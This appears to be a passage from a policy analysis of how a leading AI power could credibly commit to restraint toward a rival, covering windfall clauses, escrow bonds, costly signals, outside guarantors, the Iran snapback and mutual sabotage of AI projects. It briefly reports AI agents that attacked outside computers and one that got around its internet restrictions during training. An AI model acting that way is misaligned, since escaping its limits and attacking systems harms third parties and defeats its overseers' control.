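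Dennis and colleagues briefly consider this harder case. They suggest that an extremely dominant United States could conditionally share some benefits with competitors to assure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests, though they expect this to be politically difficult. They also argue that a believable promise to share would make losing the race less harmful, so other countries would have less reason to take risks to win it. But they cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe indicating that sharing technology in particular could have the opposite effect, by bringing a laggard close enough to the leader that it decides to race after all.

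Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that international promises are weak. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that target. That amount is small and the recipients pose no threat to the donors, so a promise to give a strategic rival a large share of national wealth would be much harder to keep.

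The Windfall Clause tries to fix the terms of sharing before anybody knows who will have to pay. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies commit themselves in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The commitment works like an income tax, with brackets based on a company's profits as a share of world output:

| Part of profits, as a share of world output | Share the company donates |
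|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion a year under the clause. They calculate that signing would cost a company about $650 million in expectation if it had a 1% chance in 2019 of reaching that position, though their stated assumptions seem to give a figure closer to $1 billion. They compare the clause to stock options, which may be worth little when a company grants them and billions when the holder uses them.

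Signing the clause costs a company little, which makes the clause practical but also fragile. A company that has to hand over $488 billion has a much stronger reason to escape the commitment than it had to avoid signing. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would use loopholes or creative accounting, or break their word. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It gave up the cap in 2025, when it restructured to attract investors, long before any company had reached windfall profits.

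A court can enforce the clause against a company, which is an advantage over a promise between governments. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that payments across borders would reduce hostile competition over AI. But a rival government would have to trust the leader's courts, and trust its legislature not to tax the windfall first. The clause could also excuse a company whose combined taxes and donations became too high. In the 2060 example, the donation is less than a tenth of the company's profits and is meant for humanity as a whole, so the rival could count on only a small part of it.

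### Two uses of escrow

In an escrow, a third party holds assets and releases or forfeits them depending on whether someone keeps a promise. A leader could put benefits for its rival in escrow before power shifted, giving up control of them, and the custodian would release them to the rival in stages as long as it kept the peace. This protects both sides from the obvious ways of cheating, but it does not reduce the payment, because the leader still has to find assets worth 1.36 today.

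The United States and Iran used this kind of escrow to end the hostage crisis in January 1981. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria approved the release of the money once the American hostages had left Iran. Iran also agreed to keep at least $500 million in a second account to pay American claims. In 2000, the tribunal that handled those claims found that Iran had left the balance below the minimum for years. The money already in escrow proved more reliable than Iran's promise to add more later.

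The other use of escrow is to hold a bond that the leader owns but forfeits if it breaks its promise. In the example, the leader would have to settle for 4.89 next period to satisfy the rival, when it could lock in 6.4. A bond worth at least 1.51 next period, which is the shortfall plus one period's interest, removes that temptation. The leader keeps the bond if it keeps its promise, so it gives up much less than it would by handing the same amount to the rival.

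The size of the bond depends on how complete the leader's advantage becomes. If the leader were certain to win a conflict that still destroyed 20% of the stakes, the bond would have to be worth 3.11, or 5.11 if the conflict destroyed nothing.

Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* reaches the same general conclusion with a small formal model. In the model, the leader holds back if the bond is worth at least as much as the leader would gain by exploiting a decisive advantage. A bond that large would restrain even an aggressive government, so the rival would not need to know which kind of government it faced. But Patell and Guest doubt that any bond a country would accept could be large enough to overcome the power shift problem.

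They suggest increasing the deposit as the leader's economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts. A growing deposit would keep pace with the leader's growing temptation to break the agreement, but it relies on the leader to keep paying after it has become dominant, much as the second account relied on Iran. Artefacts would stay rare, but the risk of losing them seems very unlikely to deter a government willing to start a war for world dominance.

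Someone also has to decide whether the leader has broken its promise and, if so, what happens to the bond. A rival that would receive the bond has a reason to stage a violation, and a custodian that would keep it has a similar motive. Destroying the bond avoids both problems, but a false alarm would then cost the leader a large sum even though it had kept its promise, and could start the conflict that the bond was meant to prevent.

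### Chips as a bond

If a bond has a fixed release date, the leader can wait until it gets its assets back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest two ways to avoid this. The first is to put AI chips in a country the leader has little control over and let the leader use them remotely. The leader could leave the chips there indefinitely because they would still be useful to it. If the leader broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

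Chips are a good choice because the leader loses less by leaving them in escrow than it would with cash. But they wear out and become obsolete. If they lost 30% of their value each period, the bond would be worth less than a quarter of its original value after four periods, unless the leader kept sending new ones. A leader that planned to break its promise could use the chips abroad for ordinary business while it built up its best computing power at home. The host would also have physical access to machines running valuable models, which the leader's security services would strongly oppose.

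Finding a host would also be difficult, because it would have to be independent enough of both states to enforce the bond against the leader and not hand the chips over to the rival. American policy is making such a host harder to find, since the November 2026 rule tightened control over advanced chips in several countries that might otherwise be candidates.

Their second solution is to hold the bond until long after the leader's AI reaches an agreed level. The rival would be fairly safe for a limited time, which it could use to catch up or negotiate a more permanent arrangement. In the worked example, suppose the rival receives all of this period's benefits, then a guaranteed share while the bond lasts, and afterwards only what the leader can credibly promise. To make the deal acceptable, the bond has to last 14 periods if the guaranteed share is 56%, but only five if it is 76%.

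A powerful leader might also take the bond back by force. As Patell and Guest point out, the custodian could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike the rival and the custodian at once. This makes seizure harder but not impossible. If the leader thought it had an even chance of recovering the bond, the bond in the example would have to be worth 3.02 instead of 1.51 to deter it. The leaders that most need a bond are also the most likely to be able to seize it. A bond therefore works best when the leader's advantage is large but incomplete, so that it would still find fighting two countries at once risky.

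### Whether abundance makes sharing easier

So far, growth has made the bargain harder because both sides valued each additional unit of benefits equally. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued that abundance should instead weaken the motive to take everything, because an extremely rich country gains little from doubling its wealth and has a great deal to lose.

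Economists often model the diminishing value of extra wealth with logarithmic utility, which gives every doubling of wealth the same value. Suppose AI makes the total available a hundred times larger. A leader that goes from half of today's total to half of the new total gains 4.6 units of utility, and taking the other half would add only 0.69. If a failed attempt to take everything would put the leader back where it is today, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 87%. For a leader that valued each unit of wealth equally, the threshold would be about 50%.

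Abundance could affect the rival even more. Suppose the rival has a 70% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of the new total, and would be left with a tenth of its present wealth if it lost. If it valued each unit equally, it would demand at least 56% of the total. With logarithmic utility, it would settle for about 9%, well below the 36% that the leader can credibly promise in the worked example. Part of this difference comes from the rival's dislike of risk and part from growth, since without growth a rival with logarithmic utility would demand at least 35%.

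The argument therefore answers the growing shortfall, but only if AI produces a lot of growth. If AI only doubled the total, sharing the increase would add 0.69 to the leader's utility, and then taking the other half would add another 0.69. Dennis and colleagues note that economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise growth, and that some expect a modest effect.

It also relies on the leader being afraid to fail. A leader that was certain to win would prefer the 80% of the total left after a conflict to a half share, however rich it already was. Abundance would make the extra wealth matter less to it, so a moral objection or a fear of disgrace might be enough to stop it from starting a conflict. But the rival would have to trust the leader to have such scruples, and could not punish a leader that lacked them.

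Only one country can be the most powerful, however wealthy both become. The Japanese officers who resented the naval ratio in 1930 objected to their country's rank, and a larger fleet at the same ratio would not have satisfied them. If being first were itself worth another 4.6 to the leader in the example, the minimum chance of success that would make an attempt worthwhile would fall from 87% to 47%.

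Security may not follow the curve either, because a country's safety depends on what its rivals can do to it. If total wealth grew a hundredfold and the rival received half, it would have fifty times as much as both countries have today, and it could spend some of that on weapons. The leader might then try to take the rival's half out of fear rather than greed. The rival has the same worry about the leader's half, and an early payment would ease that worry only if the rival could use the money to protect itself.

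## Costly restraint by the leading state

A leading state can also try to show its rival that it is restrained, meaning that it would leave the rival alone even if it were dominant. The rival doesn't know whether it faces a restrained government or an aggressive one, which would exploit any advantage. Both kinds would claim to be restrained, since both want to avoid a preventive attack. A restrained leader therefore needs to do something that an aggressive leader would not be willing to copy.

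Uncertainty about the leader's intentions is a problem of private information, which Powell separates from the commitment problem. A signal can solve the information problem only if some governments are restrained and stay that way. If every government would exploit a large enough advantage, the leader has no good intentions to reveal.

### When a concession is informative

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. In his model, two states deal with each other twice, and the first issue can be more or less important than the second. Each state knows its own intentions but not the other's. If its partner cooperates, a trustworthy state prefers to cooperate too, while an untrustworthy state prefers to exploit the partner. Being exploited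 hurts both types equally.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a version with numbers. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to a trustworthy state and exploiting its partner is worth 1, while an untrustworthy state values them the other way round. A state that its partner exploits loses 1, and if neither cooperates, both get nothing. Let t be the chance that the other state is trustworthy, and α the importance of the first issue relative to the second. With these payoffs, cooperation on the first issue reliably identifies a trustworthy state when

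2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

If α is too low, an untrustworthy state will cooperate on the first issue to set up a more valuable betrayal on the second. If α is too high, even a trustworthy state won't take the risk, though this upper limit disappears once t reaches a half. When t is one in three, the first issue has to be between two-thirds and twice as important as the second. When t is one in ten, it has to be between a fifth and a quarter as important. So a suitable concession always exists, as Kydd emphasised in later work, but states that badly distrust each other have little room for error in choosing it.

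Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for money. As Kydd predicted, cooperation was a better sign of trustworthiness when the first issue mattered more. Of the cooperative first moves, fewer than 60% came from trustworthy players when the first issue was minor, but nearly 85% did when it was twice as important as the second. However, the players cooperated much less than the model predicted. When each player had a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80% of the time, even at stakes well suited to building trust. Washington and Beijing probably start with less trust than that, although they have far more time to study each other than the players did.

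### Gorbachev's cuts

Kydd applied his model to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, without asking the West for anything in return. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to assault across rivers.

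Arnold Horelick, a specialist on the Soviet Union quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Political Impact of Soviet Decision Weighed*, thought the tank divisions mattered more than the half-million men. Kydd's reasoning supports him, because a government planning to invade Western Europe would need tanks and river-crossing units there and would lose much more by giving them up than a government that only wanted to defend itself.

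The announcement surprised American intelligence. On the day of the speech, a senior CIA analyst told senators that talk of very large cuts was "totally unfounded" (Savranskaya and Blanton 2008, *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island*). Brent Scowcroft, who became President Bush's national security adviser the following month, later wrote that the speech had created optimism with "a largely rhetorical flourish". He opposed an early summit because he thought Gorbachev would use it to weaken Western resolve.

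The sceptics had some reason for doubt. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that the Soviet Union was running short of recruits and would still have more than twice as many troops as the United States after the cuts. An aggressive government that could no longer afford its army might have made some of the same cuts.

American analysts became more confident once they saw Soviet tanks leaving. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) judged that the withdrawal was real and would significantly reduce Soviet offensive power in Eastern Europe. By September 1989, up to 2,800 of the promised 5,300 tanks had left the region. Soviet spokesmen had said the army would destroy those tanks, but it was not doing so, and it was keeping most of the artillery from the departing divisions. Moscow's decision not to use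 force when communist governments fell later that year was probably more convincing than the tank withdrawals.

Savranskaya and Blanton argue that the United States lost at least a year of possible arms reductions by being cautious. That may be too harsh on Bush's advisers, who had to judge Gorbachev's intentions while the withdrawals were still under way. A similar delay could matter much more with AI, because nine months is longer than most estimates of China's entire lag behind the United States.

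### A leader that expects to dominate

Kydd's method works only if an aggressive state would give something up by cooperating. A leader waiting for a decisive strategic advantage gives up very little, because it can't yet exploit its rival. Yoder and Haynes cite later models in which reassurance remains possible while power is shifting, but *Demonstrating Restraint* considers the extreme case, in which the leader will eventually be able to dominate its rival at almost no risk.

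In the model by Patell and Guest, the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival does not. The leader sends a signal, then the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If it doesn't, the leader gets its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive leader gains V_D from using it, while a restrained leader gains nothing.

A leader can't prove its restraint just by spending money it can never recover. In the worked example, whose figures are illustrative, the leader gets 2.4 if the rival attacks. If the rival holds back, a restrained leader that gives it the 5.6 it needs keeps 4.4, while an aggressive leader that breaks its promise next period gets 5.76. To prevent the attack, the restrained leader would spend up to 2 and the aggressive leader up to 3.36. Because the aggressive leader gains more from being left alone, it will match anything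 the restrained leader is willing to spend. Spreading the expense over many years doesn't help if the leader has to pay however it behaves. Gorbachev's cuts were different because they removed weapons that an aggressive government would have wanted to use.

Tying the leader's hands can work because the leader incurs the penalty only if it exploits its advantage. Like the bond held in escrow, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from exploitation, V_D. Both kinds of leader would accept such a penalty, so accepting it doesn't reveal which kind the rival faces.

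In one unusual case, a leader's refusal to accept a penalty can reveal that it is aggressive. An aggressive leader might fear that its rival will catch up if it leaves its advantage unused, and prefer an immediate war to that. If the penalty is also larger than V_D plus the cost of the war, the leader will refuse it. The rival then attacks because the refusal has revealed that the leader is aggressive.

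The most familiar way for a government to commit itself is to make a public promise, since breaking it would hurt its reputation. Shifting power is an especially serious problem for such promises because other states punish a promise-breaker through later dealings with it, and a dominant state might hardly need those dealings. Patell and Guest think the dominant state would still have some reason to keep its word, since ruling as a tyrant may be less attractive than being rich and admired, but they doubt this would be enough to hold it to its promise.

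### How much doubt a rival can tolerate

Even a large enough penalty may fail if the leader's aims change, which is the type shift problem. In the model, a preventive war costs the rival c, and being exploited costs it V_B. If a restrained leader might turn aggressive with probability p, and would then ignore the penalty, the rival holds back only when

p ≤ c/V_B.

If the rival thinks exploitation would be ten times as bad as war, it will tolerate a risk of at most 10%. If each American presidential election carried a 5% chance of an aggressive turn, the cumulative risk would exceed that limit after three elections.

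The leader can persuade its rival to accept a higher risk of later aggression by offering more than the minimum. In the worked example, suppose the leader promises the rival 6.6 instead of 5.6. The rival will then accept up to a 42% chance that the leader turns aggressive, provided that aggression would still leave the rival with 4.24. The limit falls to 26% if the leader would be certain to win a conflict, and to 18% if it would also suffer no losses in winning.

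A real rival would also be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States is about to get one, so Patell and Guest expect partial reassurance to be useful. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that Washington would then use it to destroy Chinese sovereignty. The overall risk is 12.5%. If Beijing will tolerate at most 10%, Washington only has to lower the last probability from 50% to 40%.

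The effect is easy to undo. If Beijing raised its estimate of the chance that a decisive advantage is possible from 50% to 80% after seeing a new model, the overall risk would rise to 16% even after the reassurance. A leader that relies on its rival's doubts therefore has to keep reassuring that rival as AI improves. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy can help by giving the rival fresh evidence about the leader's intentions, although diplomats can also lie.

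### Whether anyone would punish a broken promise

A public promise restrains a government only if breaking it has consequences. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that greater power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so. Powerful states therefore need a reputation for restraint. They found support for this argument in a nationally representative survey that asked Americans to respond to a hypothetical dispute with China.

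In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) used a survey experiment about East Asia to test whether states damage their international reputation by breaking promises of peace. Patell and Guest cite the study as evidence that the prospect of such damage can make assurances credible.

Evidence about voters at home is less consistent. Quek found in a 2017 experiment that people punish a leader who breaks a commitment to peace. But Takei and Paolino (2023) repeated an earlier study of presidents who promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it, and did not find the punishment the original reported.

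These experiments support the idea that leaders can lose public support by breaking promises, but they don't show that this loss would come anywhere near the gain from a decisive advantage. Survey respondents also lose nothing by disapproving of an imaginary president. American voters might be more forgiving of a real president who made the country much safer or richer by breaking a promise to an adversary.

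Congress could make a promise of restraint harder to break by requiring the president to consult it before a first strike. The requirement would need careful wording to cover AI-run cyberattacks, which could finish within hours and involve no service members. The War Powers Consultation Act, which Congress considered in 2014 but never passed, defined a significant conflict partly as a combat operation lasting more than a week and involving members of the armed forces. Presidents normally have to tell the congressional intelligence committees about covert action before it begins, but exceptions let them tell only eight congressional leaders or delay the notice.

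Patell and Guest suggest tightening those exceptions and increasing oversight of the Pentagon's most secret programmes when they use AI. They also warn that new rules for AI weapons could make rivals think the United States was close to building them. Beijing might then conclude that the United States is less aggressive than it had thought, but also more powerful.

### What Beijing could infer from the company pauses

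American AI companies showed some restraint in 2026. In August, after its agents had attacked outside computers, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses delayed the companies' work, but they were poor signals of how the United States would treat China. Even an aggressive government would want its companies to stop training a system they couldn't control, because that system would be useless as a weapon and might endanger its owner. The companies also kept their chips and staff, so they could resume quickly.

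Beijing should learn little about Washington's intentions from seeing American companies pause after a serious accident. Suppose Beijing initially sees an even chance that Washington is restrained, and expects the companies to pause with 80% probability if Washington is restrained and 70% if it is aggressive. Seeing a pause should then raise its estimate that Washington is restrained from 50% to only about 53%.

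A pause can make a rival more worried, since a company that stops because its model is too dangerous also reveals that it has built something powerful. A Chinese official might reasonably pay more attention to the model's power than to the company's caution.

Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. This could be more useful, because evaluators working inside a company could notice dangerous capabilities or a secret project months before the public did. But Beijing would have to trust the evaluators and hear what they found, so Americans who reported only to the company or to Washington would do little to reassure it. Evaluators also couldn't prevent a later government from taking over the models they had inspected.

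Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the policy it adopted in February 2026, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The condition makes sense because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. It is also probably more honest than an unconditional pledge that the company would abandon under pressure. But a rival could conclude that the company will hold back only while doing so doesn't threaten its lead, which is a small concession by Kydd's standard. A rival that is catching up should also expect less restraint just as it becomes a serious competitor.

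President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not put the brakes on AI, and he has opposed international rules that would restrict the technology. A foreign government that sees American companies as part of the American state might treat their pauses as restraint by the United States. But when the president publicly disagrees with the companies, that government has to judge who would control the systems in a crisis. The president is the safer guess, since he commands the armed forces and could turn to another company if one refused to help.

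Trump could oppose a slowdown mainly for economic reasons, without planning to attack China. But his statements undermine reassurance by making it hard for Beijing to read a company's pause as government policy. Beijing would learn much more from a pause that Washington ordered for reasons unrelated to an accident and that gave up some of the American lead.

### Whether restraint wastes the lead

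Critics of restraint can argue that a lead is valuable only if the leader uses it. A pause gives followers time to catch up, and a rival may accept each concession and then ask for another. Patell and Guest recognise this last danger, noting that a country that can bind itself credibly may be pressed to do so in unreasonable ways. Concessions can also weaken a political leader at home. Savranskaya and Blanton link the Soviet military's resentment of Gorbachev's cuts to the attempted coup against him in August 1991. Had the coup succeeded, the West would have faced the most dangerous kind of type shift.

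Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States by making a preventive war less likely. Washington would have to give up only the ability to destroy its rivals as independent states. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

A leading state can show this kind of restraint without slowing development. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would make this promise official doctrine and keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and sees the promises as a starting point for other measures.

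The worked example gives a rough idea of when restraint is worthwhile. With the spending example's payoffs, a leader does better to secure peace through restraint only if keeping its options open would bring more than about a 40% chance of attack. If an attack would leave the leader with nothing, the threshold falls to 24%. Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of a preventive attack low in absolute terms, so avoiding war may not by itself justify giving up so much. The case for restraint is stronger if the leader can give up less, or if it also values the rival's agreement to limit AI.

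Continued investment makes Mazarr's approach easier for Washington to accept but less reassuring to a rival that expects the American lead to grow. American restraint is easier to believe if the lead is shrinking, because an aggressive government would want to use its advantage before losing it. Each month that the United States could gain by attacking and doesn't is then some evidence that it is restrained. That evidence could persuade China to let inspectors into its data centres while the United States is still strong enough to threaten those centres. But it would not make China's own promise more believable once China had caught up.

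## Outside guarantors and the rival's own power to punish

A promise can survive a change in a country's government or intentions if someone will punish the country for breaking it. An outside guarantor has to notice the breach, be willing to punish it, and be strong enough to hurt a country that has just gained a great deal of power.

In the worked example, with its illustrative figures, breaking the promise has to cost the rising side at least 1.51, the same amount that a bond would have to be worth. The threatened penalty must be larger than that, because punishment is uncertain. Let s be the chance that punishment follows a breach, f the chance that it falls on a side that kept its word, and L the loss it causes. The promise holds when

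(s − f)L ≥ 1.51.

If a guarantor notices 80% of breaches and acts on half of those, it punishes 40% of breaches (s = 0.4), and the penalty has to be 3.78. That is more than half of the 6.4 that the rising side could lock in. A one-in-ten chance of mistaken punishment raises the required penalty to 5.04. If the rising side expects to win later without suffering any losses, its temptation grows from 1.51 to 5.11. Even a guarantor that never punished by mistake would then need a penalty of 12.8, which is more than the 10 that the rising side could lose.

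### Guarantees in civil wars

The best evidence for outside guarantees comes from civil wars. To make peace, both sides usually have to disband their armies when no neutral police or courts exist to protect them. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that this is why most peace talks fail. The two sides can often agree on how to share power, but neither can trust the other to leave it alone once it has disarmed.

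Walter studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990, and counted a settlement as successful if it ended the war for at least five years. In six of the wars, an outside power promised to protect the parties while they carried out the agreement, and all six settlements succeeded. Only two of the other 35 wars ended in a successful settlement. Many of those 35 never reached serious talks, but of the 11 that did, nine still ended in victory for one side.

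Some of these guarantees were weak. In 1972, Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie, gave Sudanese rebels little more than a promise. Britain, by contrast, agreed in 1979 to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops to Zimbabwe. Walter found that where guarantees were weak, settlements left each side with more power of its own. Sudan's southern rebels, for example, got a regional government and an equal share of the army's southern command.

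Six cases are not many, and guarantors may choose wars that are already close to ending. Walter answers that some settlements collapsed after the guarantee fell through. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides agreed to share power and form a joint army, but never carried out the deal after Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force. Her count also depends on what qualifies as success. It includes Lebanon's 1976 settlement, although historians usually date the end of the civil war there to 1990.

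According to Walter, a credible guarantor needs its own reasons to uphold the deal, enough force to punish either party, and a visible commitment such as troops on the ground. Britain was much more powerful than either side in Zimbabwe, but no outside power has that advantage over the United States or China. A guarantor in a civil war can also leave once the new government and army are working, whereas in a regime based on one state's lead, it would have to stay for as long as the lead lasted.

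However, states may need guarantees less than rebels do, because they keep their armies when they make peace. A state whose partner cheats may therefore be no worse off than before. This is roughly true of a modest limit on AI, but not if the rival drops out of the race and the leader goes on to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The rival would then be almost as exposed as a disarmed rebel army.

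### What middle powers could withhold

Countries that could never defeat the United States or China still control things both need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan produces most of those chips, and companies in Japan and South Korea supply essential chemicals and memory. Gulf states have cheap energy and are building large data centres for American AI companies. The European Union can restrict access to a market of about 450 million people.

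Much of this would work slowly. A ban on new chipmaking machines would not affect chips already installed. Withdrawing ASML's engineers and spare parts would hurt sooner, since chip factories need constant maintenance. A host country could switch off a foreign data centre almost at once, but the leader could move its most important work home first, as it could with chips held as a bond.

In the worked example, a permanent cut-off deters the rising side if it takes away about 15% of each period's benefits. If the rising side can find substitutes that shrink the loss by 30% each period, the cut-off must take away 56% at the start. A country with far better AI than anyone else's would probably find substitutes faster than countries do today, although it would still have to build the factories.

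Middle powers could also put more pressure on China than on the United States. China imports most of its oil, while the United States exports more energy than it imports. ASML depends on American parts, so Washington could retaliate quickly against a Dutch embargo. Most of the important suppliers are American allies, and several rely on the United States for their defence. Middle powers could help guarantee China's promise if China is catching up, but Washington's promise is the one that needs a guarantee if the American lead is growing.

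Even the leverage over China is partly used up. The Netherlands already keeps ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and members of Congress want allies to stop selling and servicing older ones too. A supplier that has already cut off sales to China can no longer threaten to do so, though it could offer to resume them.

The suppliers would also have to act together. Walter warns that a guarantee from a group is less credible than one from a single state, because hesitation by any member suggests that the group will not act. Each supplier would lose sales by joining an embargo and could gain sales by staying out.

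Market access may influence companies more than governments. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe expect firms to join their proposed cartel partly to avoid exclusion from lucrative markets. A company that depends on foreign sales has to take that threat seriously, but a government that had taken control of its best AI systems to gain military dominance might accept the lost sales.

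### The UN snapback on Iran

A guarantor may also be unwilling to punish a violation when one occurs. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to prevent this by making punishment the default. Iran agreed to give up two-thirds of its centrifuges and 98% of its enriched uranium, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. The danger for Western governments was that Iran might cheat later and Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions.

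Resolution 2231, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), let any permanent member use its veto to block continued sanctions relief. Any country in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to carry out its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless it passed, six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force. Britain or France could therefore notify the Council, veto the resolution, and restore the sanctions without anyone else's agreement.

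This "snapback" was set to expire ten years after the deal took effect. Iran also said that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. Two months earlier, Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran had suspended inspections. Two resolutions to extend sanctions relief failed in September, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the snapback mechanism expired. Sakshi Post's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* reports that 43 people and 78 organisations went back on the UN list.

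The snapback mechanism worked as designed, but enforcement did not follow. Russia and China deny that the snapback was valid and say the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports that at a Council meeting in March 2026, the United States accused the two countries of blocking the committee that oversees the sanctions. France said that secrecy surrounded Iran's 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several weapons.

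In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the mandate for the experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions on Iran. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), they had already rejected eight candidates for the panel, and the committee still had no chair. Britain insists that the sanctions bind every UN member. But Resolution 2231 had removed the veto only from the decision to restore sanctions, so Russia and China could still obstruct their enforcement.

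The snapback also applied only to Iran. When the United States left the deal in 2018, it faced no automatic penalty, and Iran's main remedy was to exceed the deal's limits. An AI agreement would need a penalty for the leading state too. A reversed veto could stop Washington or Beijing from blocking that penalty, but other countries would still have to cut their trade with one of the world's two largest economies, and they have not managed to act together in this way even against Iran.

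### Sabotage as enforcement

If no outsider is strong enough to enforce the deal, the rival may have to enforce it itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to respond to a bid for dominance with sabotage, and think that fear of sabotage could prevent such a bid. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may become powerful enough to dominate everyone else. The government therefore has reason to stop the project either way, perhaps by secretly sabotaging a training run or, at the extreme, destroying data centres. If each side knows that the other would do this, neither should try to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang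 combine this threat with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to keep the United States competitive.

In the worked example, a leader that would otherwise race ahead holds back if it sees more than about a 40% chance of a successful attack by the rival. The rival has to detect the project, decide to act and succeed. If each step has a 70% chance, the combined chance is only 34%, and the leader races ahead.

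Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to it for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The first is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The second is that there would be no obvious threshold for attacking, which Mazarr expects because superintelligence would arrive in many small steps. Without a clear threshold, each government would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and might start a war over a misreading.

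AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also warns that governments could miss a real bid for dominance or mistake ordinary work for one. False alarms could easily be common. Suppose one large project in ten is a bid for dominance, and a government's intelligence service flags 80% of such bids and 10% of harmless projects. More than half of its warnings would be false. A leading state that expects sabotage even if it doesn't seek dominance has less reason to hold back.

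Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated part of this criticism. They want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Secretly sabotaging a single training run would also not require strikes on hundreds of sites. But secrecy can weaken enforcement. Karl Mueller notes in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the victim of a covert attack may not know who carried it out. If a leading state blames a failed training run on bad luck or a criminal gang, it will not learn to keep its promises.

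In a later reply to critics, quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use [artificial superintelligence] against them." Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja ignore the possibility that visible restraint could build such trust. If a rival would not believe in that restraint, the argument is a good reason to want some deterrent, but it does not show that sabotage would be an effective one.

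Timing may be the more serious weakness. In Mazarr's account, a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike, so the threat of a strike might encourage it to hurry. The argument for MAIM itself includes a similar point. As Wildeford summarises it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the first country to build superintelligence would probably improve its cyber defences along with everything else. Sabotage might therefore stop a leader from becoming dominant, but it could not make a leader that was already dominant keep its promises.

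Punishment by an outsider or the rival can secure a promise of later restraint only if it would still hurt after power has shifted. In the worked example, the rival can protect itself if it will still be able to raise the share of the stakes destroyed in a future conflict from 20% to 39%, or to 51% if the leader is certain to win. Nuclear weapons that survived the leader's advances could do this much damage, at least if the rival's survival was at stake, but a hacking unit that depended on flaws in the leader's software probably could not.

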